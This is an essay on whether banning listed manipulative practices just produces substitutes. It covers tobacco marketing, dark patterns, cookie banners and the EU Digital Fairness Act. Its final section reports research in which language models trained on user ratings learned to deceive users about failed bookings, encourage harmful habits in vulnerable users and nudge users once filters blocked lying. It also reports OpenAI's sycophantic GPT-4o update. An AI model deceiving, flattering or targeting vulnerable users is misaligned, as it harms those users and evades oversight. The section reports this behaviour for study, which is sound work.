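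A meta-analysis that BMJ Group summarised in January 2025 pooled 16 studies with about half a million participants. Bans on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting, but with no detectable difference in quitting. Most of the studies covered partial bans. They were also mostly observational, without a direct comparison group, and all had at least a moderate risk of bias, so the bans may not explain all of the difference.

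These results conflict less with the older ones than they seem to. The older studies measured a country's total consumption, which depends mainly on people who already smoke. If a ban works by stopping some teenagers from starting, total consumption will respond slowly. Consistent with this, the meta-analysis found a larger reduction in smoking in studies that followed a ban for five to ten years than in shorter ones. The evidence therefore doesn't show that partial bans achieve nothing, although comprehensive bans probably achieve more.

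### How "light" became "gold"

Bans on particular words provide a cleaner test, because a company can replace a word without changing the product or the budget. "Light" cigarettes have small holes in the filter that let in air, which lowers the tar reading on a smoking machine. But smokers often block the holes, take more puffs or inhale more deeply, and the cigarettes are no less harmful than others. Many people switched to them instead of quitting. From June 2010, American law prohibited "light", "mild", "low" and similar descriptions.

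When the FDA banned "Light" descriptors on cigarettes, manufacturers replaced them with colours. Connolly and Alpert (2014), in *Has the tobacco industry evaded the FDA's ban on 'Light' cigarette descriptors?*, examined Philip Morris's manuals for retailers, company filings, sales data and a national survey. Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold, and the ultra-light version became Silver. Before the change, Philip Morris attached notices to the packs, one of which read, "Your Marlboro Lights pack is changing, but your cigarette stays the same" (Research Live, *FDA orders tobacco giant to hand over market research*). After the ban, 92% of smokers in the survey said they could easily identify their usual brand, and sales of the former lights did not change.

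Smokers can recognize a brand without being misled by it, so their beliefs about the cigarettes matter too. In a follow-up with two co-authors, Alpert (2017) cites studies in which consumers took colour names and colour-coded packs to mean much the same as "light" and thought those cigarettes less harmful. Years after the change, smokers of Marlboro Gold were still more likely than smokers of Marlboro Red to wrongly believe that their cigarettes contained less tar and nicotine than regular ones.

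Alpert then looked at the whole population and found no effect of the ban on the market share of low-tar cigarettes. The proportion of smokers who smoked lights fell from 61.6% before the ban to 56.4% after it, but it was already declining. New smokers were about as likely as before to start on lights, although this estimate was imprecise. The change in the odds could have been anywhere from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of three quarters.

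Total cigarette consumption per person kept falling after the ban, but 37% more slowly than in the three years before it. This is weak evidence against the ban, because a large rise in the federal cigarette tax in 2009 had probably steepened the earlier decline. The unchanged market share is stronger evidence. Together with the surveys of beliefs, it comes close to meeting both conditions the thesis requires, because the substitute misled people in the same way and sold about as well.

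Banning the word "light" made no difference, even though the word had influenced smokers' choices. A systematic review, *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, describes a study in which researchers showed 397 adult smokers two packs of the same brand, one marked "Light" and the other "Full flavour", and 62% said they would buy the "Light" pack. The review also covers two before-and-after studies of national bans on such words. One found no change in how much people smoked or how many quit. In the other, fewer people smoked lights after the ban, but the share smoking regular cigarettes rose by a comparable amount, so the ban may have corrected the false impression there without reducing smoking.

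A word is unusually easy to replace because its meaning is a convention. Philip Morris only had to tell its customers once that the gold pack held the same cigarette. In the earlier model's terms, "gold" was a near-copy with almost all the strength of the original. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted against "natural" and "additive-free" in the marketing of two cigarette brands. *A descriptive content analysis of greenwashing tactics used in US cigarette advertisements* reports that both companies kept using terms such as "earth-friendly" and "simple", and pictures of leaves and farms.

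The American law, however, was broader than a simple list. It also covered "similar" words and required the FDA's permission for any claim of reduced risk, even an implied one. The FDA first argued that a renamed cigarette was a new product that needed approval. The manufacturers sued, and a court ruled that only physical changes to a cigarette could trigger that requirement. According to Alpert, the same judgment confirmed that the FDA had other powers to demand prior approval of statements on labels. The colour names therefore survived partly for a reason that a better list would not have fixed: the FDA lost in court over one broad power and did not stop the names with its others.

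### Plain packaging prescribes the whole pack

Plain packaging laws specify everything a company may print on a pack, instead of listing what it may not print. They set the colour of the pack, the typeface and the position of the brand name, so a company gains nothing by designing a new logo or choosing a new shade of gold. Australia introduced plain packaging in 2012, and plain packs appeared in Britain from May 2016.

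Tobacco companies moved to whatever the rules left open, starting with the brand name. British manufacturers had already begun renaming their products after the European Parliament approved rules in 2014 that forbade some descriptions. *Cigarette brand diversity and price changes during the implementation of plain packaging* documents examples such as "green" for menthol cigarettes, and "sky blue" and "bright blue" in place of "smooth". Plain packaging stopped companies from printing these colours on the pack but still let them print the colours' names.

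Matthes and colleagues describe other adaptations. Companies introduced flavour capsules and recessed filters, and sold packs with bevelled edges or unusual proportions. In Britain they launched a cigarillo that closely resembled a cigarette but could still come in a branded pack, because the law exempted cigarillos. Each adaptation used something the rules did not cover, such as the design of the cigarette, the shape of the pack or a product outside the legal definition of a cigarette. Governments can prescribe more. Uruguay, for instance, allows each brand only one variant, so companies have no variants to distinguish with colour names.

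The review found no documented cases of companies ignoring plain-packaging laws or complying in name only. By contrast, a quarter of its 211 sources on advertising rules reported that companies ignored the rules. This may mean a prescribed design is easier to police, since an inspector can compare any pack with the specification. But only 15 sources covered plain packaging, and Matthes and colleagues warn that the number of sources reflects what people have documented, not how often something happens.

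Of the review's sources on advertising rules, 80% described companies getting around them, most often by moving to another channel. A source qualified for the review only if it reported the industry doing something that could weaken a rule, so laws that companies quietly obeyed could not appear in it. The review is therefore a good guide to the forms that substitution takes, but it provides almost no evidence of how often bans succeed.

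### Subliminal advertising

Some bans have led to no visible search for substitutes, and the ban on subliminal advertising is the usual example. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had raised popcorn sales by more than half by flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. The public was alarmed, and several countries and broadcasters banned the technique, which British broadcasting law still prohibits.

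Vicary later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed a message 352 times during a popular programme, telling viewers to telephone, and telephone use did not rise. Later laboratory experiments have found some effects under narrow conditions, for example on which brand of drink people choose when they are already thirsty. None of these experiments suggests that advertisers gave up a powerful tool.

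This makes the ban weak evidence that lists work. Advertisers who lose nothing by complying have no reason to look for a replacement, so their compliance shows only that the technique was not worth keeping. The British rule also covers more than flashed words, since it bans any technique that exploits the possibility of influencing viewers without their being fully aware of it. A regulator who judged the items on a list by counting breaches would rate items like this one highest, and would rate the ban on "light" lower even though it targeted something that worked.

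Smoke-free laws may be a better example of a ban that left little room for substitutes. Matthes and colleagues suggest that comprehensive smoke-free laws give companies fewer ways around them because they regulate where people smoke rather than how products are promoted. A smoker in a smoke-free bar has few alternatives to going outside, although companies have since marketed e-cigarettes for indoor use. The comparison with manipulation is loose, however, because a persuader barred from using one message can nearly always use another.

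### Letter and spirit in the British advertising code

British advertising rules combine specific prohibitions with a general duty meant to catch substitutes for the banned practices. A committee of industry bodies writes the CAP Code, which covers non-broadcast advertising, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether advertisements comply. The Code has detailed sections on products such as medicines, alcohol and food, and broader rules against misleading people. It requires advertisers to follow its spirit as well as its letter.

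One specific rule forbids advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. An advertiser can try to get around it by describing the treatment without naming the drug. Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights February 2026* (2026), a law firm's digest of rulings, reports on an advertising feature that did this, with phrases such as "How do prescription-based treatments support weight loss?". The ASA ruled that the feature still promoted a prescription-only medicine, because it looked at what the words would lead a reader to want.

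The new restrictions on junk food have worked out differently. Since 5 January 2026, the Code has included rules on "less healthy" food and drink (Mason, 2026, *ASA monthly insights April 2026*). They prohibit paid online advertisements for such products only if the product is identifiable. Images that showed Haribo and Swizzels sweets with their prices broke the rule, according to *ASA*, an account of the first decisions by the law firm Freeths.

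In July 2026 the ASA considered complaints about paid online advertisements for offers such as "pizza from only £10". *Less healthy foods* (Flynn, 2026) explains that four of the complaints failed. Each advertisement showed food, but none named or otherwise identified the particular product pictured. They complied because the rule depends on whether viewers can identify a product, not on whether the picture tempts them. A campaigner could fairly say that a photograph of a pizza beside a price makes people want pizza, and that the restrictions were meant to reduce such temptation.

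The two outcomes differ because one gap was accidental and the other was deliberate. Nobody drafting the ban on promoting prescription medicines meant to allow advertisements that hint at the drug, so the ASA could interpret the rule according to its purpose. Under the food restrictions, lawmakers deliberately left companies free to advertise their brands, and Matthes and colleagues cite concerns that companies will use this freedom to keep promoting themselves. When lawmakers create a gap as a compromise, that compromise is part of the rule's purpose, so a regulator who closed the gap by interpretation would be rewriting the law.

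The ASA does have an advantage in speed. It published its first rulings on the food restrictions within four months of their taking effect, and it uses an AI system to search for online advertisements that promote prescription medicines. Faster enforcement gives a substitute less time to earn money. Other advertisers also learn early, and fairly exactly, what the ASA will accept.

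## What happened when laws named dark patterns?

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as one that lets them subscribe with one click but makes them phone to cancel. Legislators in the European Union, India and South Korea have banned specific lists of dark patterns. Websites are useful for studying how well such lists work because a firm can redesign a page in an afternoon, and researchers can examine thousands of pages and can sometimes test the same designs on volunteers.

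### The European blacklist

Annex I of the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the model for the older British list. The annex began with 31 practices, 23 misleading and 8 aggressive, and few of them involved websites. In 2019 the EU added some that did, including fake reviews and search results that hide that a seller paid for its ranking.

The directive treats every listed practice as unfair "in all circumstances", so an authority has to prove only that a hotel commissioned fake reviews, as in Britain. It does not have to prove that the hotel lacked professional diligence or that the reviews affected anyone.

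The list also limits what national governments can do. The directive sets a single level of protection for the whole EU, and member states may not go further, with a few exceptions such as financial services. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not keep its general ban on combined offers, which give customers one product when they buy another, because Annex I did not mention them. A country that spotted a new trick therefore could not add it to the blacklist and had to prove each case under the directive's broader standards.

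Changing the list required revising the directive, which meant a proposal from the European Commission, agreement between the European Parliament and the governments in the Council, and then new laws in every member state. This can take years, as it did with "dual quality" goods, which companies sold in different countries under the same brand and packaging but with different ingredients. The Commission published a notice on the problem in 2017, the legislature acted in 2019, and member states had until late 2021 to change their laws. Even then, the legislature put the practice under the broader rules on misleading conduct, not on the blacklist.

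### The Indian and South Korean lists

India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines in November 2023 that name 13 dark patterns. They are false urgency, basket sneaking (adding items to a shopper's basket), confirm shaming (making people feel guilty for saying no), forced action, subscription traps, interface interference, bait and switch, drip pricing (revealing charges one at a time), disguised advertisements, nagging, trick wording, recurring software charges that users don't notice, and fake virus warnings that lead people to install malware.

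Several of these items each cover a range of designs. India defines false urgency as falsely "stating or implying" urgency or scarcity, and "or implying" would probably cover a shop that runs one short sale after another, even if its countdown clocks are accurate. The guidelines also begin with a general definition of a dark pattern, based on misleading or tricking users into doing something they did not intend.

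South Korea's list is shorter and more exact. An amendment to its e-commerce law, in force since February 2025, covers six practices:

- raising a subscription's price, or turning a free trial into a paid one, without fresh consent
- showing only part of the price at first
- selecting paid options for the customer in advance
- making one choice look much more prominent than another
- obstructing cancellation
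- repeatedly asking people to change a decision they have made

The Korea Fair Trade Commission, which enforces the law, had described 19 kinds of dark pattern in guidance in 2023. The legislature added these six because existing laws did not cover them well, much as a regulator would add items to a blacklist after watching what traders did.

A precisely worded ban has precise limits. The Korean rule on repeated requests does not apply if customers can choose to stop the requests for at least seven days, so a company that offers this choice can ask again on the eighth day and still comply. Even then, the ban achieves something, because customers can get a week without requests.

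In 2024 the Advertising Standards Council of India, an industry body, and the design firm Parallel examined 53 popular Indian apps and found at least one dark pattern in 52 of them, with an average of 2.7 per app. The most common, which they called privacy deception, is not one of the 13 named patterns. The apps seem to have substituted it for the banned patterns, but a single survey cannot show whether they adopted it after the ban or had used it all along. In June 2025 the authority told online platforms to audit themselves, and 26 of them had declared themselves free of dark patterns by November. A company's own declaration is weak evidence, particularly when the company also decides what counts as a dark pattern.

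The early Korean results are more encouraging. The Korea Fair Trade Commission reported in 2025 that it had found 45 suspected violations at 36 companies, and that the companies had corrected them voluntarily. A short list of easily recognized practices makes this kind of enforcement quick. But the commission was looking for the six listed practices, so its count doesn't show what replaced them.

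### What the prevalence figures can show

The most quoted European figure comes from a 2022 study for the European Commission, which found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. The researchers examined 75 sites and apps by hand. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), a statement by a federation of consumer organisations, cites the figure as a reason for new legislation.

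Estimates of how common dark patterns are depend heavily on the method. In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur and colleagues used a program to read the text on about 11,000 shopping sites and found dark patterns on 11% of them. The program could not detect misleading colours or layouts, so the true share was higher. In a sweep published in January 2023, the Commission and national authorities looked for just three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one on 148 of 399 online shops, or 37%, although the result is sometimes quoted as over 40%.

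The share of sites with "at least one" dark pattern is also a poor measure of change. Suppose each site has ten places where it could use a dark pattern, and there is an independent 30% chance that it does so at each one. The share of sites with at least one is then

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If a new law halved the use of dark patterns at each of those places, the share would still be 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. A newspaper could accurately report that four sites in five still manipulate their users, though users would encounter half as many dark patterns as before.

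None of these figures measures substitution. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same sites before and after a ban, count both listed and unlisted practices, and find out whether the replacements worked as well. The sweep does provide good evidence that some shops broke the ban rather than finding a way around it. It found false countdown timers on 42 of the 399 shops, about 15 years after the European ban on false time limits took effect.

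This distinction matters because a firm that expects no penalty has no reason to look for a substitute. In the invented A/B test, the false timer brought in 60 extra buyers and the renewed sales brought in 50. A shop that is certain to escape punishment keeps the timer. If the expected penalty exceeds the profit on ten buyers, the shop switches to the renewed sales. Even a much larger penalty for the timer would not bring back the plain page, because the shop could avoid it by switching. Weak enforcement produces open violations, and stronger enforcement of the same list may produce substitution. Widespread violation shows that a ban has failed, but not for the reason given in the thesis.

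Many shops also get dark patterns from suppliers rather than searching for techniques themselves. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied dark patterns to other websites as ready-made features, such as messages about what other customers had supposedly just bought. A regulator could remove dark patterns from many shops by stopping one supplier, but a supplier that found a lawful near-copy could deliver it to all its customers in a single update.

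### Cookie banners

Cookie banners are the best-documented case of companies redesigning an interface around specific legal demands. A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device, often to track them for advertising. EU law requires consent for this, and since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, that consent has had to be free and informed. The law did not prescribe the banner's design.

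In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens and colleagues collected the consent banner designs that five leading suppliers had placed on 680 popular British websites. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions the researchers took from European law: consent had to be explicit, refusing as easy as accepting, and optional boxes unticked by default. About half the sites had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks to reach than "accept all".

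They then tested some of the designs on 40 people, using a browser extension that showed different banners on the websites participants visited. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the first effect was large enough to explain why companies hid the button and why regulators concentrated on it.

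France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave websites until the end of March 2021 to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them. At the end of that year it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. Google added a "reject all" button across Europe in 2022. In January 2023 a taskforce of European data protection authorities reported that the great majority of them considered a cookie banner unlawful if its first screen had an accept button and no way to refuse.

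The taskforce did not agree on a general standard for colour and contrast and left them to case-by-case assessment, which gave many designers leeway. A banner can have a bright "accept" button beside a pale grey link that reads "continue without accepting". In December 2024 the CNIL ordered several publishers to change banners that offered a way to refuse but made it hard to notice, for example by running it into a block of text or by repeating the accept button. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), by Utz and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website in which highlighting and preselecting the accept option had a large effect on people's choices.

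The campaign group noyb checked more than 500 websites in spring 2021 and found that 81% had no reject option on the first screen and 73% used misleading colours or contrast. Most of the sites must therefore have used both techniques, so when regulators removed one, companies already had the other and did not need to invent a replacement.

Another response was a more obvious substitution. When the French deadline arrived in 2021, some publishers, including the owner of the film site AlloCiné, began asking visitors to either accept tracking or pay about €2 a month. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (Rasaii et al., 2023) found such banners on only 0.6% of some 45,000 websites, but on 8.5% of the thousand most popular in Germany. These banners don't need misleading colours, because few people will pay to read one article. Whether they manipulate anyone is debatable. A visitor who understands both options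 has not been tricked, and publishers have to earn money somehow. But someone who wanted the reject button to give people a free choice about tracking would say that these banners defeat the ban's purpose.

The latest measurements are mixed. In 2025, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) checked the country's 1,000 most popular websites and contacted those that fell short. It reported in December that more than 95% now met its tests, which included whether refusing cookies was as easy as accepting them. Nouwens and colleagues had found 12.6% on a different sample, so this suggests a very large improvement. The result is good evidence that a regulator can enforce a specific, visible requirement when it checks every site.

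But a clearly visible reject button may not work. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, used a program to operate the banners on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to reject cookies, 65.4% probably went on collecting data after the program had refused. The rule on buttons changed the banners more reliably than it changed data collection. Some of the continued collection may have been due to incompetence, since a website can contain code from dozens of other companies. Either way, collecting data after a refusal breaks the law outright rather than exploiting a gap in it.

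### How much do mild dark patterns achieve?

A list of banned practices tends to start with the most flagrant ones, because legislators can agree on those. How much the list accomplishes depends on how well the milder practices work, which Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested on 1,963 American adults in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*.

The participants answered a survey about privacy, then learned that they had been signed up for an identity theft protection service. It would be free at first, with a monthly fee later. They believed the offer was real. One group simply chose whether to accept or decline.

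A second group saw mild dark patterns. Their first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", with no button for refusing. To decline, those who chose "Other options" had to agree that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and give a reason. A third group saw aggressive patterns. People who tried to decline had to wait on each of a series of screens about identity theft, then answer a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to refuse.

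| Group | Accepted the service | Increase over the plain choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

A ban on the aggressive design alone would leave a seller with the mild one, which achieved 47% of the aggressive design's effect. The ban would still do some good, because 16 fewer people in every hundred would sign up. But the seller might lose less than these figures suggest. Only the aggressive patterns made participants noticeably angrier, so a firm that wants its customers to come back has a commercial reason to avoid them even if the law allows them. If firms act on that reason, a list of flagrant practices mostly bans what careful firms would have avoided anyway.

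Mild patterns also had a stronger effect on people with less education. Price made no measurable difference in either dark-pattern group, with about as many people accepting at $8.99 a month as at $2.99. People weighing up the offer would have responded to a price three times as high, so this is some evidence that the designs bypassed people's judgment.

In a second, larger experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual techniques. About 15% of people accepted a plainly worded offer, compared with about 30% when the cost was in less visible text. Trick questions and obstruction also worked well, while appeals to guilt and to what other people were doing had moderate effects. A message urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance.

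That last result weakens the case for giving false urgency a prominent place on these lists. If urgency messages don't work, banning them achieves as little as banning subliminal advertising did. One experiment can't settle this, especially since its participants were offered a service they had not asked for. A shopper who already wants a mattress may respond differently to a countdown clock. Still, drafters tend to list the practices that look most objectionable, and these results suggest that those are not always the most effective.

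Laws can also list mild techniques. The South Korean rule on prominence could apply to the "recommended" button, and India's list names confirm shaming. The experiment therefore counts more against short lists of extreme practices than against longer lists that also cover milder ones. The drawback of longer lists is that milder techniques are closer to ordinary selling, since plenty of honest shops recommend a product.

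### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. Its explanatory memorandum describes the old directive as a general safety net from a time before influencer marketing, in-app purchases and the large-scale use of personal data to hold people's attention. The proposal would keep the existing general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the old blacklist. It would also add a chapter on "digital fairness".

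Article 10 of that chapter addresses dark patterns in three ways, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The first paragraph bans any online interface that is likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The second bans a new list of designs in all circumstances. The third lets the Commission add to or modify that list.

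The general ban defines manipulation in two ways. "Deceive or manipulate" refers mainly to the method, and "distort economic behaviour" to the outcome. The wording closely follows a ban in the EU's Digital Services Act, but that ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices already covered by consumer or data protection law. The new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would probably cover the renewed sales with accurate countdown clocks, which the old blacklist, read literally, does not cover.

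The new blacklist has ten items, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions false claims of low stock, extras ticked in advance and nagging pop-ups. The list also includes fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision. Although these practices are specific, several of them cover a range of designs. A ban on complicated refusal applies however a designer complicates it, so it leaves fewer near-copies available than a ban on grey buttons would.

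#### Faster updates

The Commission would change the list by "delegated act", which lets it adopt detailed rules without passing a new law, though Parliament or the Council can object. This addresses the weakness that the dual-quality dispute exposed, but a delegated act still takes far longer than an A/B test.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power, which they had proposed themselves, but argue that it is too narrow. The Commission could update only the digital part of the blacklist. Changing the rest would still require new legislation, so a new trick used in a shop or on a doorstep would stay off the list for years. They suggest moving the power to Article 5, where it would cover the whole list.

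There may also be a legal obstacle. Under the EU treaties, the legislature can delegate only the non-essential parts of a law to the Commission. Blacklisting a practice makes it illegal without any assessment of its effects, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a debate over whether that counts as essential. If a court ruled that it does, the Commission could be left with power over little more than the details.

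#### The rule against circumvention

As Sibony and colleagues summarise it, Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. The chapter requires, for instance, that customers can cancel a subscription online in a few clicks. A company might provide a cancel button but put it on a page that keeps failing to load. Article 29 would let an authority act against that design even if no specific ban described it.

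The rule seems less suited to cases where a trader replaces a listed practice with an unlisted one. A shop that removes its false stock warnings and starts hiding its delivery charges has complied with the ban on those warnings, and it has not undermined that ban by finding another way to sell. An authority would have to show that the new practice was itself manipulative, either under Article 10's general ban or under the rules on misleading conduct. Article 29 also applies only to the digital chapter, so it would not protect the old blacklist. Authorities would therefore have to rely mainly on the general ban to stop substitutes, and applying it requires the kind of argument that a blacklist is meant to avoid.

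#### Support and criticism

Consumer and digital rights groups mostly like the blacklist. Before the proposal, the DSA Observatory, a research project on EU platform law, had published a call for both a stronger general clause and a longer blacklist. BEUC supports the proposal because it would make clear what is banned. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, gives the most practical argument for a list in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*. The argument is that existing law often prohibits these designs already, but they spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. On this view, a list is useful mainly because it makes well-known practices easier to prosecute, which it can do even if it never covers a new one.

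The technology industry draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge* (2026) that the EU should first enforce the rules it has. It also warns that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could apply to reminders to turn on two-step login or check a security warning. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, since a list that ignores effects will sometimes ban helpful conduct. An exception for security messages would solve the problem, but it would also give companies a reason to present more of their messages as security messages.

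To improve enforcement, the proposal would let the Commission investigate some widespread infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, these powers are the more important reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. If weak enforcement caused the many violations found in the sweep, the powers could reduce them more than the ten new items would. But the powers would also give firms a stronger reason to look for substitutes for the banned techniques.

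Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical of Article 17, on features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Companies could leave these features on if they let users turn them off. The Commission had considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

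Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of the cookie banners, with confusing settings that frustrate people until someone proposes weakening the law. The comparison is reasonable because the rule again requires a control and leaves much of its design to companies that lose money when people use it. But regulators now know how companies made cookies hard to refuse, and both the general ban and Article 29 could apply to a hard-to-find off switch.

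Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on the proposal when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described it on 12 November 2026, and both can change the text. If they adopt it with the proposed timetable, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, the 2005 directive and its blacklist remain the law.

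## What happens when a language model is trained against forbidden behaviours?

AI researchers can train two copies of one model, penalize a behaviour in only one of them, and compare the results. Regulators cannot run the same market both with and without a ban, so these experiments give clearer evidence about bans than the history of regulating cigarettes or cookie banners. However, the users are usually simulated, and some of the tasks have little to do with persuasion.

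### Learning to manipulate from user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model learns to manipulate people when training rewards it for pleasing them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if the user had clicked "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth as "thumbs down". They trained the model to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

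They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, which a faulty tool failed to book | Hide the failure, mostly by lying about it |
| Advice | Help in deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
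| Politics | The model's view on a disputed topic | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible for the booking task, where no user can see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with users who mostly rewarded sound advice. A minority, whose background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

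The model could identify vulnerable users even without a label as obvious as "gullible". In one variation, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that. In another, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

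Any ban is harder to enforce when a model targets only vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable and an inspector reads 50 conversations at random, the chance that none of them involves a vulnerable user is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Standard public tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also failed to detect the targeting, since the model that targeted 2% of users got the same scores as the original model.

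### Filtering out the harmful conversations

An outsider can often see that a user has rewarded a bad reply. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before they could serve as good examples. They tried four kinds of filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles for judging harm
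- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto on anything above 2
- the general instruction again, but with the vetoed conversations used as examples of what to avoid

Only the last of these penalized the behaviour. The other three threw away the vetoed conversations, so the model was neither rewarded nor penalized for them.

In the booking task, users gave low ratings when the model admitted that something went wrong. Without a filter, the model mostly learned to say that the booking had succeeded. With a filter, it learned to talk users out of the booking instead of lying, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is a nearest unblocked strategy, and some of the same nudging had already appeared alongside the lies in the unfiltered training.

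All four filters checked whether the model's behaviour was harmful, which is closer to a general clause than to a list of techniques. For the booking task, the researchers also gave the filter the failed tool call and an instruction that hiding errors from the user was a form of deception. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the filter, still missed much of the nudging. In practice, the rule covered only what GPT-4o-mini could recognize, so its broad wording left the same kind of gap as a list.

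The nudging meets part of the thesis's standard for a substitute, because it earned good ratings and kept users from learning why they had no booking. But it probably did less harm than the lie. A traveller who relies on a booking that doesn't exist may be stranded at the airport, while one discouraged by the model only misses a trip. The first traveller will eventually discover the lie, though, as Williams and colleagues point out, and the second may never find out that the tool failed.

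#### Where the filters helped

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. The benefits of the finer harm score and of using vetoed conversations as bad examples were not additive when the two were combined.

The filters detected harm best in therapy and politics, where encouraging theft or endorsing an extreme opinion is easy to spot. Most of the conversations that passed the filters in these settings were harmless or borderline, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones. Rewarding mild encouragement apparently also made stronger encouragement more likely, even though the filters would have rejected it.

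This complicates Armstrong's hope that a system would learn a general restriction from a few examples. A model may generalize from the behaviour its trainers let through as well as from the behaviour they forbid. A rule that removes the flagrant cases but rewards the mild ones can therefore teach the flagrant behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

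### Simulated users and real ones

Williams and colleagues describe some features of their settings as unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a harmful action in the advice setting always had a good experience. They argue that a small fraction of real users might plausibly reward bad behaviour, and that the 2% result suggests a small fraction is enough. They did not test on real users because repeatedly deploying a model trained this way would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

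In the booking task, the tool's error message also included an instruction not to suggest the booking after an error. The model could follow that instruction by talking the user out of the trip, so the message may have made this substitute easier to find than it would be in a real booking system.

The model was also small. Unfiltered training produced much more problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models too, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but the switch from lying to nudging comes from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A stronger judge might have caught the nudging, and a stronger persuader might have found something subtler, so this result doesn't settle what happens when both improve.

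A study with real people provides better evidence that ratings encourage misleading replies. Williams and colleagues cite this study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions.

A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users complained that the new model flattered them, and the company withdrew it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's evaluations had missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because it had done well in A/B tests.

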